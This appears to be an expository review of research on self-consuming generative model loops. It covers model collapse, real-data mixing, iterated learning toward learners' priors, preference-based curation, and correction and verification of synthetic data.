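*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* tests how the share of real data in training affects collapse. The researchers drew ten-dimensional points from a mixture of five bell curves and retrained a diffusion model for 20 generations, adding new real points each time. With 10 percent real data, the generated points spread out progressively until the distribution had lost much of its shape. With 50 percent, they spread moderately and the structure survived, and with 90 percent, the distribution remained stable.

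The researchers measure error by how far the ratio of the model's probability to the true probability is from 1. They square this difference and average it over the real distribution. Mixing in a share r of real data multiplies the difference by 1 − r, and so multiplies the squared error by (1 − r)². An error made m generations ago therefore contributes only

(1 − r)²ᵐ

of its original size. After ten generations, about 12 percent of an old error remains at a real share of 10 percent, but only about one millionth at 50 percent. The full result holds up to constant factors, and it assumes that the new errors are small and have a finite total over all generations. If every generation keeps adding a noticeable error, the model cannot converge to the real distribution.

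### A diffusion sampler that stops early

Diffusion models can also shift in one direction when no sampling setting favors typical images. Removing noise step by step becomes unstable near the end, so programs usually stop slightly early and leave a little noise in the output. Stopping early is also called truncation, but it is unrelated to the StyleGAN2 setting of that name.

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, prove that stopping early is enough to change where the loop ends up, even with unlimited data, perfect learning and otherwise exact sampling. Let Sₖ be the real distribution after k rounds of this slight blurring. With a constant share r of new real data, the loop converges to a single fixed point:

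r × [S₁ + (1 − r) × S₂ + (1 − r)² × S₃ + …]

The first term comes from new real data, which go through the sampler once before they appear in the next model's output. The later terms come from data that have gone through it several times, and they carry more weight when the share of real data is low.

Suppose the real data follow a bell curve with mean zero and variance 0.25, and the noise has variance 1. If each round replaces 1 percent of the output's variance with 1 percent of the noise's variance, one round raises the variance to 0.2575. If 10 percent of the training data in every round is real, the variance eventually settles at about 0.32, more than nine times as far from the true value as it was after one round.

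In this example the variance grows, but a low λ makes it shrink. As the share of real data approaches zero, the fixed point approaches pure noise, which is varied but retains nothing of the original data. Fine details, such as separate peaks, fade sooner than broad features, such as the average.

Khelifa and colleagues also prove that the compounding disappears if the program stops a little closer to the end with each generation and the leftover noise approaches zero. When learning and sampling are imperfect, the retraining loop stays within a certain distance of the ideal fixed point. They checked the theory on mixtures of bell curves and on CIFAR-10.

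### When models label the data

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied a similar problem in models that label images or complete sentences. In each round, people provide m new examples, and the latest model provides the labels or completions for another k. A new model then trains on all of these examples plus the existing data. The images and prompts always come from the same source, so only the labels and completions can change.

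One example is a set of photographs of female health workers that contain no clue to whether the person is a nurse or a doctor. If two-thirds of the human labels are "nurse", a model that always gives its most likely answer labels everyone a nurse, and those labels enter the next dataset. A model that samples its answers labels two-thirds of the women nurses on average, which preserves the original frequency.

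Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the average bias in a model's answers differs from the bias in its training data by no more than δ. This must hold however the training data are labelled. If δ also does not grow with the dataset, they prove that the total difference from the human data never exceeds

δ × (m + k) / m

The multiplier equals one divided by the share of new examples that people provide, so it is 2 when the model supplies half of the new answers and 5 when it supplies 80 percent. Fu and colleagues found the same factor for generative models.

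In Taori and Hashimoto's first experiment, half of the images showed dogs, and the classifier supplied 80 percent of the new labels. Over 90 rounds, the fraction of images it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points. When it supplied half of the new labels, the rise was 0.3 points. The classifier always gave its most likely answer, but most of the images were clear enough that this answer was right. Taori and Hashimoto also cite evidence that classifiers that fit their training data exactly tend to reproduce its label frequencies, even when individual images are ambiguous.

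The second experiment used imSitu, a dataset for training models to identify an activity and the people taking part in it. For activities where people had labelled between 60 and 80 percent of the images as female (about 70 percent overall), the first model labelled 90 percent as female. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97 percent when the model supplied 80 percent of the new labels, and 95 percent when it supplied half. Most of the shift therefore happened before any feedback, and the loop added 5 to 7 points. For activities with a male majority, the predictions became more male, so the process amplified whichever majority was already there.

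The third experiment used GPT-2 to compare beam search with nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens, here those that make up 90 percent of the total probability. The model wrote 80 percent of the new text in each round, and each round of fine-tuning restarted from the original pretrained weights. The results after 13 rounds were:

| Measure | Sampling method | First model | Last model |
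|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations | Nucleus sampling | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Toxic continuations | Beam search | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per text | Nucleus sampling | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Quotation marks per text | Beam search | 2.5 | 5.7 |

Toxicity fell under beam search because the first model was already less toxic than the human text, 23 percent of which was toxic, and the loop widened that gap. The number of quotation marks more than doubled and exceeded the theoretical bound. Taori and Hashimoto think the bound failed because a language model with beam search is not guaranteed to be calibrated. Even nucleus sampling is not completely faithful, since it discards the least probable tokens. This may explain the smaller rise under nucleus sampling.

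Training the model for five times as many epochs, until it overfitted its data, stabilized beam search. The last model then used 0.8 quotation marks per text instead of 5.7. This is hardly a practical solution, however, because the first model's perplexity on test text rose from 32 to 599, and a quarter of its five-word sequences also occurred in the training data, up from 11 percent.

### From 60/40 to 100/0

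The sampling rule alone can cause these shifts. As a simplified example, suppose 60 percent of the real answers to a question are A and 40 percent are B, and every model learns the frequencies in its training data perfectly. If each model samples answers at the frequencies it learned, the outputs remain 60/40 on average. With 1,000 samples, the share of A typically moves by about 1.5 percentage points in a generation and is about equally likely to rise or fall. If the model always gives its most likely answer, every output is A after one generation.

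Lower temperatures fall between these two cases. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so 60/40 becomes 69/31 in the first model's outputs. If each model then trains only on those outputs, the next two models produce 83/17 and 96/4. Real data can stop this progression before B disappears:

| Sampling rule | First model's outputs | Third model's outputs, replace | Eventual outputs with 50% new real data |
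|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful sampling | 60/40 | 60/40 on average | 60/40 on average |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69/31 | 96/4 | 90/10 |
| Most likely answer | 100/0 | 100/0 | 100/0 |

Adding real data doesn't change the outputs in the last row. When half of the data is real, the training set settles at 80/20, so each model still learns that B is a fairly common answer but never outputs it. Someone inspecting the training data would therefore miss the problem.

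As in the flattery example, repeated runs would distinguish this shift from random drift. When each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, drift would eventually make B universal in about 40 percent of lineages, whereas choosing the most likely answer makes A universal in nearly all of them.

Always choosing the most likely answer also makes the loop very sensitive when two answers are almost equally common. If A starts at 51 percent and an earlier model's outputs reduce it to 49 percent, every later model will answer B when each trains only on the previous model's outputs. The earlier model shifted A's share by only two percentage points, and the sampling rule caused the rest of the change. Experimenters who want to measure how strongly one model influences its successors should therefore repeat the loop with faithful sampling.

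## Transmission-chain experiments and convergence to the learner's bias

Even if every model samples faithfully, a loop can shift in one direction because of how the models learn. Anyone who learns from limited data fills the gaps with expectations, and in a chain of similar learners the same expectations apply at every step. Psychologists and linguists studied such chains long before the model collapse experiments, under the name iterated learning, in which one person learns from another's examples and then produces examples for the next. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) recounts a 1932 version by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who asked people to copy a picture of an owl from memory. Each copy went to the next person, and after 20 rounds the drawing showed a cat.

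### Why the chain converges to the prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends if every learner follows Bayes' rule. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis h a probability before any data arrive. After seeing data d, she updates it to

p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)

where p(d | h) is the probability that h would produce these data. In the simplest case, she then picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities and generates data from it for the next learner.

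Griffiths and Kalish prove that the chance of a learner holding a given hypothesis converges to its prior probability, whatever data started the chain. To see why, suppose one learner's hypothesis already follows the prior. Her data then have the overall probabilities p(d), and the next learner holds h with probability

Σ p(h | d) × p(d) = p(h)

where the sum covers all possible data. The prior is therefore a fixed point. If the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other, it is the only one. The starting data enter the chain once, while the prior enters at every step.

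For Griffiths and Kalish, the prior covers everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, including limited memory, the learning algorithm and data from other sources. It need not be an innate belief. For a language model, it would include the architecture and the starting weights.

### A worked example with two languages

Griffiths and Kalish illustrate the result with two languages, here called A and B. Each has one word, "gavagai", which its speakers use for some objects and not for others. The languages agree on half of all objects. Each learner sees one object and hears whether the previous learner uses the word for it. Speakers make a mistake 5 percent of the time. Each learner's prior probability for A is 60 percent.

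If the languages agree on the object, the learner has no new evidence and stays at 60 percent. If the response fits A, the probability of A rises to

(0.95 × 0.6) / (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4) = 97 percent

and if the response fits B, it falls to 7 percent.

Now suppose the previous learner speaks B. The object is uninformative 50 percent of the time, the response fits B 47.5 percent of the time, and it fits A by mistake 2.5 percent of the time. The new learner therefore adopts A with probability

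0.5 × 0.6 + 0.475 × 0.07 + 0.025 × 0.97 = 36 percent

The same calculation gives 76 percent if the previous learner speaks A. Repeating it gives these results:

| Learner | Chance of speaking A if the chain starts with A | If it starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 76% | 36% |
| 2nd | 66% | 50% |
| 3rd | 63% | 56% |
| 5th | 60% | 59% |

Each learner reduces the gap between the columns to 40 percent of its previous size. Individual chains keep switching between the languages, so there is no absorbing state.

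### Learners who pick the most probable hypothesis

The outcome changes if each learner adopts whichever language is more probable. A then wins whenever the object is uninformative. A learner taught by a speaker of B adopts A 52.5 percent of the time, but one taught by a speaker of A adopts B only 2.5 percent of the time. In the long run, the share of learners who speak A is

0.525 / (0.525 + 0.025) = 95 percent

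Any prior between 50 and 95 percent gives the same result, so a 51 percent preference for A is enough. By symmetry, a prior of 49 percent would leave A with only 5 percent. The end point still shows which language the learners favour, but no longer how strongly. Griffiths and Kalish note that the usual way of training neural networks can be interpreted as this kind of learning.

Their theorem for learners who sample assumes that:

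- all learners have the same prior and produce data in the same way
- each learns only from the previous learner, as under replace
- each correctly judges how likely a given language is to produce the data.

Sampling at a low temperature breaks the last assumption, because outputs no longer occur with the probabilities the learned model gives them. The chain must also be able to move between hypotheses. It could not do so if A and B disagreed about every object and nobody made mistakes, because all later learners would speak the first learner's language.

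### Chains of human learners

The same two researchers and a colleague tested the prediction on 288 psychology students in 2007. Each student saw 50 pairs of bars and learned to predict the length of one bar from the other. The student's answers to 50 test questions then became the next student's training pairs. The researchers started eight chains of nine students from each of four patterns: a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve and random pairs.

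Earlier studies had suggested that people learn rising lines most easily, and 28 of the 32 chains settled on a rising line within a few generations. One chain did not settle, and three ended with a falling line. Two of those three had also started with a falling line, so the starting pattern may still have had some influence, but the numbers are too small to tell.

A chain can also reveal a bias that is hard to see in a single learner. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, showed 30 students six objects, each ten times, with two invented names in varying proportions. The students then chose a name for each object ten times. They seemed to copy the proportions they had seen. When a name had appeared three times out of ten, they chose it 3.6 times on average. Only six students used a single name for each object.

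The researchers then ran ten chains of five students on the same task. By the fourth generation, every student used one name per object. A control experiment used coin flips. Each chain started with nine heads and one tail, or the reverse, and each student predicted ten further flips. Nine of the ten chains moved toward an even split, so repetition alone does not make learners more consistent.

Reali and Griffiths model the bias with a number α. A learner who has seen a name x times out of N estimates its share, on average, as

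(x + α/2) / (N + α)

This is like adding α/2 imaginary observations of each name. Values of α/2 below 1 favour using one name almost all the time, and values above 1 favour an even split. The best-fitting value was 0.026 for names and 4.38 for coins.

In the formula, each generation multiplies the average distance from an even split by N/(N + α). With ten coin flips this factor is 0.53, so the effect of a lopsided start fades quickly. For names it is 0.995, so the effect takes about 130 generations to halve. The bias made the students consistent within four generations, but according to the model, the starting frequencies still largely determined which name won. Someone who measured only consistency would wrongly conclude that the starting data no longer mattered.

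### Chains of prompts

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran similar chains with GPT-4 without further training. In one task, they gave the model a man's age and asked how long he would live. For the next prompt, they drew a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps and estimated that the answers settled after two steps, compared with up to 11 in other tasks. The final answers broadly resembled those from human chains.

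In the coin task, GPT-4 received the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. Its predictions moved toward nearly all heads or nearly all tails. This pattern resembles the human chains for names more than the human chains for coins.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, question whether transmission-chain results reveal a model's prior. If a model repeats the share of heads it sees, so that seven heads out of ten become 70 out of 100, random drift takes the chain to all heads or all tails even though the model has no preference for extremes. The starting share sets the odds of each outcome.

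They test this by running the chain from different starting points. GPT-4o-mini's coin predictions ended where this copying rule predicts, so they depended on the start. The predictions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B did not depend on the start. GPT-4o ended near all heads from every start, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads. Cui and Yu do not interpret this as a belief that coins are biased. When the result is the same from every start, the starting data have lost their influence, but a minor quirk of the model can determine the end point.

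In the lifespan task, every model reached similar answers regardless of the starting age. The same model can therefore preserve the starting data in one task and lose them in another.

### From prompts to retraining

These chains leave the model's weights unchanged, unlike recursive training. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, credit Ren and colleagues' *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024) with connecting the two. They say Ren and colleagues proved that if learning from a prompt approximates Bayesian inference, the convergence result applies to models that learn from their own outputs, and each generation amplifies the prior biases. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) also cites the work as evidence that subtle biases grow gradually. The paper argues that model collapse, usually regarded as drift, shows text slowly adapting to models instead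 of people.

"Amplification" can mean two things here. When learners sample, the outputs move away from the starting data until they match the prior. The outputs can become much more lopsided than the prior, as in the shift from 60 to 95 percent, if learners instead pick the most probable hypothesis.

Small neural networks show a similar effect when each generation trains on the previous one's output. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik with 300 generations of ten networks each. The networks had a learning bias toward monotone quantifiers. "At least three" is monotone because it stays true as more objects fit the description, which "an even number of" does not. The chains began with random meanings and produced monotone ones.

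### Ten generations of LLaMA-2 and Mistral

Guo and colleagues tested the theory on two language models with 7 billion parameters each, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. They started with 50,000 passages from the Pile, a large text dataset. In each of ten generations, they fine-tuned the original base model on the current passages and used the fine-tuned model to write 50,000 new passages. They ran each condition five times.

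Their main measure, systematicity, is the correlation between how similar sentences are in meaning and how similar they are in grammatical structure. They also tried an artificial starting text with completely regular grammar, and two filters that each kept 70 percent of the passages. One filter chose passages at random, while the other used a larger model to select those that did best on question answering, consistency and summarization.

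| Model and condition | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, no filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| LLaMA-2, regular starting text, no filter | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| LLaMA-2, random filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| LLaMA-2, quality filter | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Mistral, no filter | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Mistral, quality filter | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Without a filter, systematicity rose and then fell in both models, and only the quality filter sustained it. In the unfiltered LLaMA-2 text, vocabulary also halved, and regularized forms such as "goed" and "swimmed" replaced irregular verbs. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32 percent of its variety, compared with 88 percent for the most common quarter.

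Guo and colleagues argue that ordinary model collapse would only reduce systematicity, whereas cultural evolution would first raise it and then reduce it. They also argue that the early rise could not have come from removing noise, because it appeared even when the starting text was regular. But the rise in that condition was only 0.02, and five runs of the main unfiltered condition differed by up to 0.04 at generation 10. The fall and the effect of the quality filter are much clearer than the early rise.

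The evidence for convergence is suggestive but incomplete. The two LLaMA-2 starting texts differed by 0.11 in systematicity, and after ten generations the difference was 0.02, as one would expect if the learner's bias determined the end point. However, systematicity was still falling at generation 10. The estimates of when the loop would nearly converge are generation 17 in one appendix and generations 25 to 30 in another. Very different texts can also have the same systematicity, just as the students became equally consistent while using different names.

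The end point may also depend on the sampler. The main runs used a temperature of 0.8 and discarded the least probable tokens. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 gave a systematicity of 0.24 at generation 10, while raising it to 1 gave 0.37. The values in the table therefore reflect both the learner and the sampler.

### How long the starting outputs matter

If the learner's bias determines the end point, an early model's outputs have little lasting influence. Suppose a lineage starts with a flattering model and is still flattering many generations later. This could mean that the learner favours flattery, and then a neutral start would have led to the same result. Experimenters can test this by starting otherwise identical lineages with different outputs, as Cui and Yu did.

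The convergence that the theorem describes can take a very long time, though. The figures below come from applying the published formulas to the examples above, not from experiments. With one example per learner, the effect of starting with language B more than halves in a single generation. With ten examples, the effect takes about 44 generations to halve, and the tenth learner still has a 91 percent chance of speaking B. With 100 examples, halving takes over 100 trillion generations.

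Graded tendencies fade faster than this, because nearly identical frequencies are hard to tell apart even with a large dataset. In the coin model with 10,000 flips per generation, the effect of the starting point takes about 790 generations to halve, and this time grows roughly in proportion to the number of flips.

Guo and colleagues' loops did not follow that rule. The researchers estimated convergence by generation 15 with 5,000 passages and by generation 25 to 30 with 50,000, so ten times as much data only about doubled the number of generations needed. This may be because the sampler shifts the text by a similar amount however many passages it generates.

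Starting outputs can persist indefinitely if the amount of data per learner grows over the generations. Chazelle and Wang prove that growth with the logarithm of the generation number is enough when the learners choose among a finite set of hypotheses. In the two-language case, about 38 examples for the first learner and 152 for the millionth would give every learner at least a 95 percent chance of still speaking B. They also show that growth roughly in proportion to the generation number is enough for some continuous quantities.

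Accumulating data has a similar effect. Suppose a coin chain starts with nine heads in ten flips, and every learner sees the original flips plus all later ones. By Reali and Griffiths' formula, the average share of heads falls from 90 percent to 71 percent and stays there, whereas under replace it falls to 50 percent. The prior matters less and less as the data accumulate. (This differs from the persistent offset described earlier, which does not shrink as the dataset grows.)

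New real data can also outweigh the learner's bias. Suppose each learner in the two-language case sees ten examples, and an original speaker of B, rather than the previous learner, teaches one learner in ten. In the long run, about 92 percent of learners speak B, compared with 40 percent without the original speakers. The real data determine most of the outcome, so an early model's outputs still have no lasting influence.

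Successive models may also have different biases. If a chain with one example per learner has settled at 60 percent A, and all later learners have a prior of 20 percent for A, the share of A falls to 35 percent, then 25 percent, then 22 percent. If the prior keeps changing, the chain may never settle, and the most recent learners' biases matter most.

An earlier model can also affect the next learner's bias, either because training continues from the earlier model's weights or because a new base model trains on web text that includes its outputs. Convergence to the learner's bias would then preserve some of the earlier model's influence. Guo and colleagues kept earlier models from affecting the bias by starting each generation from the same base model.

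## Loops in which people or filters choose the training data

Samplers and learners can push a loop in one direction on their own, but often people also choose among a model's outputs. Midjourney, an image generator, returns four pictures for each prompt, and users can ask for a larger version of the one they prefer. The JourneyDB dataset contains only the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from earlier users' picks. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out where a loop ends up if users' picks become the training data in every generation.

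### From a user's pick to the next model

Each output x has a reward r(x), a number for how much users like it. The model draws K outputs at random, and the user picks x from among them with probability

exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x₁)) + … + exp(r(x_K))]

The user is more likely to pick the output with the higher reward, but does not always do so. If two pictures have rewards 0.1 apart, the user picks the one with the higher reward 52.5 percent of the time.

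The next model trains only on the picks and, in the idealized version, learns their distribution perfectly. An output can appear in any of the K places, so its new probability is

p′(x) = p(x) × average of K × exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x)) + the same term for K − 1 other outputs]

When K is large, the sum in the denominator is close to K × Z, where Z is the average of exp(r) over everything the model currently produces. K then cancels:

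p′(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)) / Z

Each generation multiplies an output's probability by the exponential of its reward, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

Z is the same for all outputs, so it drops out when you compare two of them. Suppose one type of picture makes up 1 percent of the outputs and has a reward 0.1 higher than everything else. Its odds start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of e⁰·¹, or 1.105, per generation. They reach even when e⁰·¹ᵗ = 99, after about 46 generations, and another 46 bring the type to 99 percent. Selection is weaker when users have fewer pictures to choose from, so the same type needs about 62 generations to reach half of the output with four pictures and about 94 with two. A small K also limits the effect of strong preferences, since no output's probability can grow by more than a factor of K in one generation.

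After t generations, an output's probability is proportional to p₀(x) × exp(t × r(x)), where p₀ is the first model's distribution. Ferbach and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback has an ideal solution of the same form. In that method, developers train a model to earn a high reward and penalize it for moving away from its starting point. Picking for t generations corresponds to a penalty of strength 1/t, so the longer the loop runs, the less holds the model to its original distribution. (Researchers have also repeated explicit preference training on models with a planted trait.)

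The average of exp(r) keeps rising as long as some outputs have higher rewards than others, and the size of the rise is at least proportional to the variance of exp(r). A distribution is therefore a fixed point only if all its outputs have the same reward. If the first model gives the best outputs some probability, the loop converges to its original distribution restricted to those outputs. For example, if two kinds of picture tie for the highest reward and the first model produced them in a ratio of 3 to 1, the final ratio is also 3 to 1. (This assumes unlimited samples. With finite samples, the ratio would drift.)

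### Choosing airplanes, and choosing clear pictures

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs divided equally into ten classes. In every generation, their image generator produced 50,000 pictures, and the selection rule kept 2,500 for retraining, using an image classifier in place of the users.

In one experiment, the reward was five times the probability that the classifier gave to "airplane". A picture with a probability of 1 was therefore about 148 times as likely to win as one with a probability of 0. This is a much stronger preference than 0.1, and the outputs collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds.

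A second experiment rewarded the classifier's confidence, whatever class it chose. The class shares still became more and more unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Precision rose while FID got much worse, mostly because of the unequal shares. Three independent runs gave similar results. A filter meant to select for quality can therefore also favor some kinds of content.

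### How much real data it takes to restrain a preference

In a third experiment, the training data contained two real images for each selected one. The classes stayed about equally common, and the average reward rose before levelling off.

Without selection, the real distribution can be a fixed point of a loop with a constant real share. Selection rules this out whenever rewards differ, because the picks always contain more high-reward outputs than the model produced. The table shows where the large-K rule leads if a type makes up 1 percent of the real data:

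| Reward advantage | No real data | 10% real data | 50% real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 84% | 23% |

With 10 percent real data, each generation multiplies a rare type's share by 0.9 × exp(advantage) and then adds a small contribution from the real data. An advantage of 0.1 gives a multiplier of 0.995, so the type stays fairly rare. An advantage of 1 gives a multiplier of 2.4, and the type takes over most of the output.

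Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit on how common any output can become when selected outputs make up a small share of the training data. If users choose among four outputs, the proof applies only while selected outputs make up less than a quarter of the data. With one selected example for every four real ones, no output can become more than four times as common as it is in the real data.

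Accumulating data slows selection but doesn't stop it, as with a persistent offset. By the same rule, a type with an advantage of 1 needs about 60 generations to grow from 1 percent to half of the output, compared with five when new data replaces the old. With an advantage of 0.1, it needs more than ten billion billion generations instead of 46, so accumulation can make a weak preference irrelevant in practice.

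### Selection against random drift

Random drift can eliminate a type that users prefer, especially while it is rare. Population genetics offers a way to estimate how often this happens. In 1962 the geneticist Motoo Kimura derived a formula for the probability that a gene variant eventually takes over a whole population. Applied to a loop that draws M samples per generation, it gives

[1 − exp(−2Msp)] / [1 − exp(−2Ms)]

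where p is the type's starting share and s is its proportional advantage per generation. For small rewards and many options, s is roughly the reward advantage. The application to AI models is an analogy, since the formula assumes independent draws, faithful copying and an advantage that never changes.

With a million samples and no advantage, a type that starts at 0.1 percent of the output has a 0.1 percent chance of taking over. An advantage of 0.0001, far too small to notice in one generation, raises that chance to about 18 percent. Even if the type escaped early loss and grew at its expected rate, it would need about 69,000 generations to reach half of the output.

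A type's chance of taking over depends most on how many copies there are at the start. Even with an advantage of 0.1, a type that occurs only once has about an 18 percent chance of taking over. With 100 copies, it is almost certain to do so.

The formula also applies to the earlier example in which flattery started at 5 percent and took over in 40 of 100 lineages. With 10,000 samples per generation, an advantage of 0.0005 would be enough to produce that result. A filter whose preference is too slight to detect in a single round could therefore look like steering by an earlier model.

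### When a model's owner and its users both choose

A company usually filters a model's training data before the public sees any outputs. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models this as two selections, one by the model's owner and one by the public, with different rewards. The owner picks examples and trains the model on them. The public then picks from the new model's outputs, and these picks are added to the pool the owner selects from next time.

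The analysis gives three outcomes, depending on how much the owner's favourites overlap with the public's. If they are the same, only those favourites survive. If they partly overlap, only the shared ones survive. If they don't overlap at all, only favourites of the owner survive, and the public's preferences decide which ones.

The last result depends on how the two selections combine. Suppose that in every generation each example had to pass both, with many options each time. Its probability would then be multiplied by the exponentials of both rewards, and the order of the selections would make no difference. Take three kinds of text with these rewards:

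| Text | Owner's reward | Public's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Text B would win even though it is nobody's favourite, whereas the theorem predicts that A would win. Selecting first therefore does not by itself give an owner an advantage.

Falahati and colleagues also prove that when owners and publics have different favourites, no loop of this kind can simultaneously keep some of each side's separate favourites, give both sides equal influence and reach the same end point from every start. But in all three outcomes they derive, at least one side's separate favourites disappear anyway, so this impossibility theorem shows little about the conflict between the other two properties.

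In a small test, GPT-2 was fine-tuned on short sentences, and the owner and the public each preferred certain lengths. When both preferred four words, the average sentence length reached four words within ten rounds. When their preferences didn't overlap, the average first moved toward the owner's range and then settled around four words. It is unclear whether this second result supports the theorem, because the paper gives the owner's range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, and only the latter includes four.

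### Curation when models share data

Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that train partly on each other's outputs. They prove that the pair settles at a single stable point if both receive enough real data. They then ask what happens at that point if one model gets more curated data.

Their main experiment used two image generators trained on CIFAR-10. A formula based on colour replaced the human users, favouring warm tones for the first model and cool tones for the second. Each training set was half real images and half curated ones. The researchers then added 2,000 curated images to the first model's 8,000 training examples, which raised the curated share to 60 percent.

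When at most 30 percent of the first model's synthetic data came from the second, extra curation made the first model's images warmer, as intended. When that share was larger, extra curation lowered the first model's reward, because the second model's selector, which preferred cool images, had chosen many of the added examples. When the two models depended on each other most heavily, both had low rewards and extra curation made little difference.

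Curation can backfire even if the selected examples point in the right direction. Suppose the selection raises a desired feature by one unit and lowers a second feature by one unit. If the other model responds to each unit of the second feature with two units of the first, the desired feature changes by 1 − 2 = −1. (This is a simplified version of an example from Zhang and colleagues. With their own numbers, the loop would move away from its fixed point instead of settling there.)

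Such changes can be hard to see in the usual tests. In another experiment, one small language model summarized long articles, a second paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on data from the other. Each model's score on its own task barely moved, but its behaviour on the other model's kind of input changed.

Sharing data makes models more alike even when nobody selects the data. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) analyse networks of models that start with different real data. If two models draw their synthetic data equally from both and each matches its training data exactly, making half of their training data synthetic halves the difference between their average outputs. Making 90 percent of it synthetic reduces the difference to a tenth. Experiments with four image generators mostly matched this analysis, since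 diversity between the models fell faster when they shared more data. The exception was models that trained alone, whose remaining differences came largely from instability.

### Preferences that change with exposure

Users' tastes are fixed in the models described so far, but Wei and colleagues let them change in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. Users choose by the exponential rule, and after each generation their preferences move a little toward the average features of the new model's outputs.

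Without outside data, this loop can end with any single output as the only one left, and with users who have come to prefer it above everything else. The starting point determines which output remains. If an output is already common and users already lean toward it, it becomes more common and strengthens their preference for it.

With enough reference data mixed in, however, the loop has only one equilibrium and reaches the same model and preferences from every starting point. But the proof covers only mixtures that are almost entirely reference data, with about one synthetic example in ten billion at the preference strength used in the experiments. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so much less reference data may work.

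The experiments used CIFAR-10 and ran for 20 rounds. When users initially preferred airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10 percent of the outputs to over 95 percent. When users initially preferred cats, cats became the dominant class instead. With 90 percent reference data, the classes stayed close to equal under both initial preferences.

These runs only modestly support the theory of changing preferences. At the rate used in the main runs, preferences could move less than a fifth of the way toward the model's outputs in 20 rounds. A fixed preference for airplanes would also have produced airplanes. At other rates, the shift was faster or slower, but lock-in still occurred. The runs with 90 percent reference data could not diverge much, whatever the users preferred.

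The reference data need not resemble the original data, so whoever supplies them can choose the end point. Wei and colleagues set out to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each above 8 percent of the outputs, even though users initially preferred airplanes. They assigned the rarer classes a higher collection cost and computed the cheapest mixture that should meet this target. When this mixture made up 33 percent of the training set, all four classes were still above 8 percent after 20 rounds. When evenly balanced data made up 50 percent instead, all four fell below it. Raising the share of balanced data to 80 percent met the target, but cost about 1.5 times as much as the designed mixture.

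### Repairing outputs

Instead of choosing among outputs, a program can repair them. Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, analyse a loop that keeps all the real data and corrects the synthetic data before each round of training. Their ideal corrector changes the model's distribution p into

(p + γ × p*) / (1 + γ)

where p* is the best distribution the model family can represent and γ is the strength of the correction. At γ = 1, the result is an equal mixture of the model's own distribution and p*. In their stability bound, correction divides the part of the error that passes to the next generation by 1 + γ.

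This corrector works much like a supply of fresh real data, since p* is the closest the model can get to the real distribution. The theorem therefore shows how outside knowledge helps a loop, but a practical corrector has only partial information about the real distribution.

Gillman and colleagues used a model that generated human movements from written descriptions, and a controller in a physics simulator imitated each movement as closely as physics allowed. The loop ran for 50 generations. The hardest version used only 64 real movements and added 64 synthetic ones in each generation.

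Without correction, the movements became less faithful to their descriptions, and some bodies sank through the floor. With correction, the results were close to those of a model that kept training on the real data alone. But the simulator couldn't handle people interacting with objects, so the researchers removed all movements involving chairs before the experiment. Sitting down on a chair could therefore disappear from a loop that relied on this simulator for new data.

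A simpler corrector for handwritten digits had a different bias. It replaced every generated digit with the nearest of 16 typical versions of that digit. After 50 generations, the model trained with this correction still produced legible digits, while many of the uncorrected model's digits were illegible. But the corrected data could contain at most 160 different images, so any further variety had to come from the real data.

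### Filtering outputs with a checker

*Beyond Model Collapse* argues for using a checker to discard bad synthetic examples, because recognizing a good example is often easier than producing one. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies this for linear regression, with a person or a better model as the checker. Filtering improves the model at first and prevents collapse, but in the long run the model's estimates converge to the checker's, which may be wrong. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) examines the same kind of model and varies how strict the checker is relative to the model's initial error.

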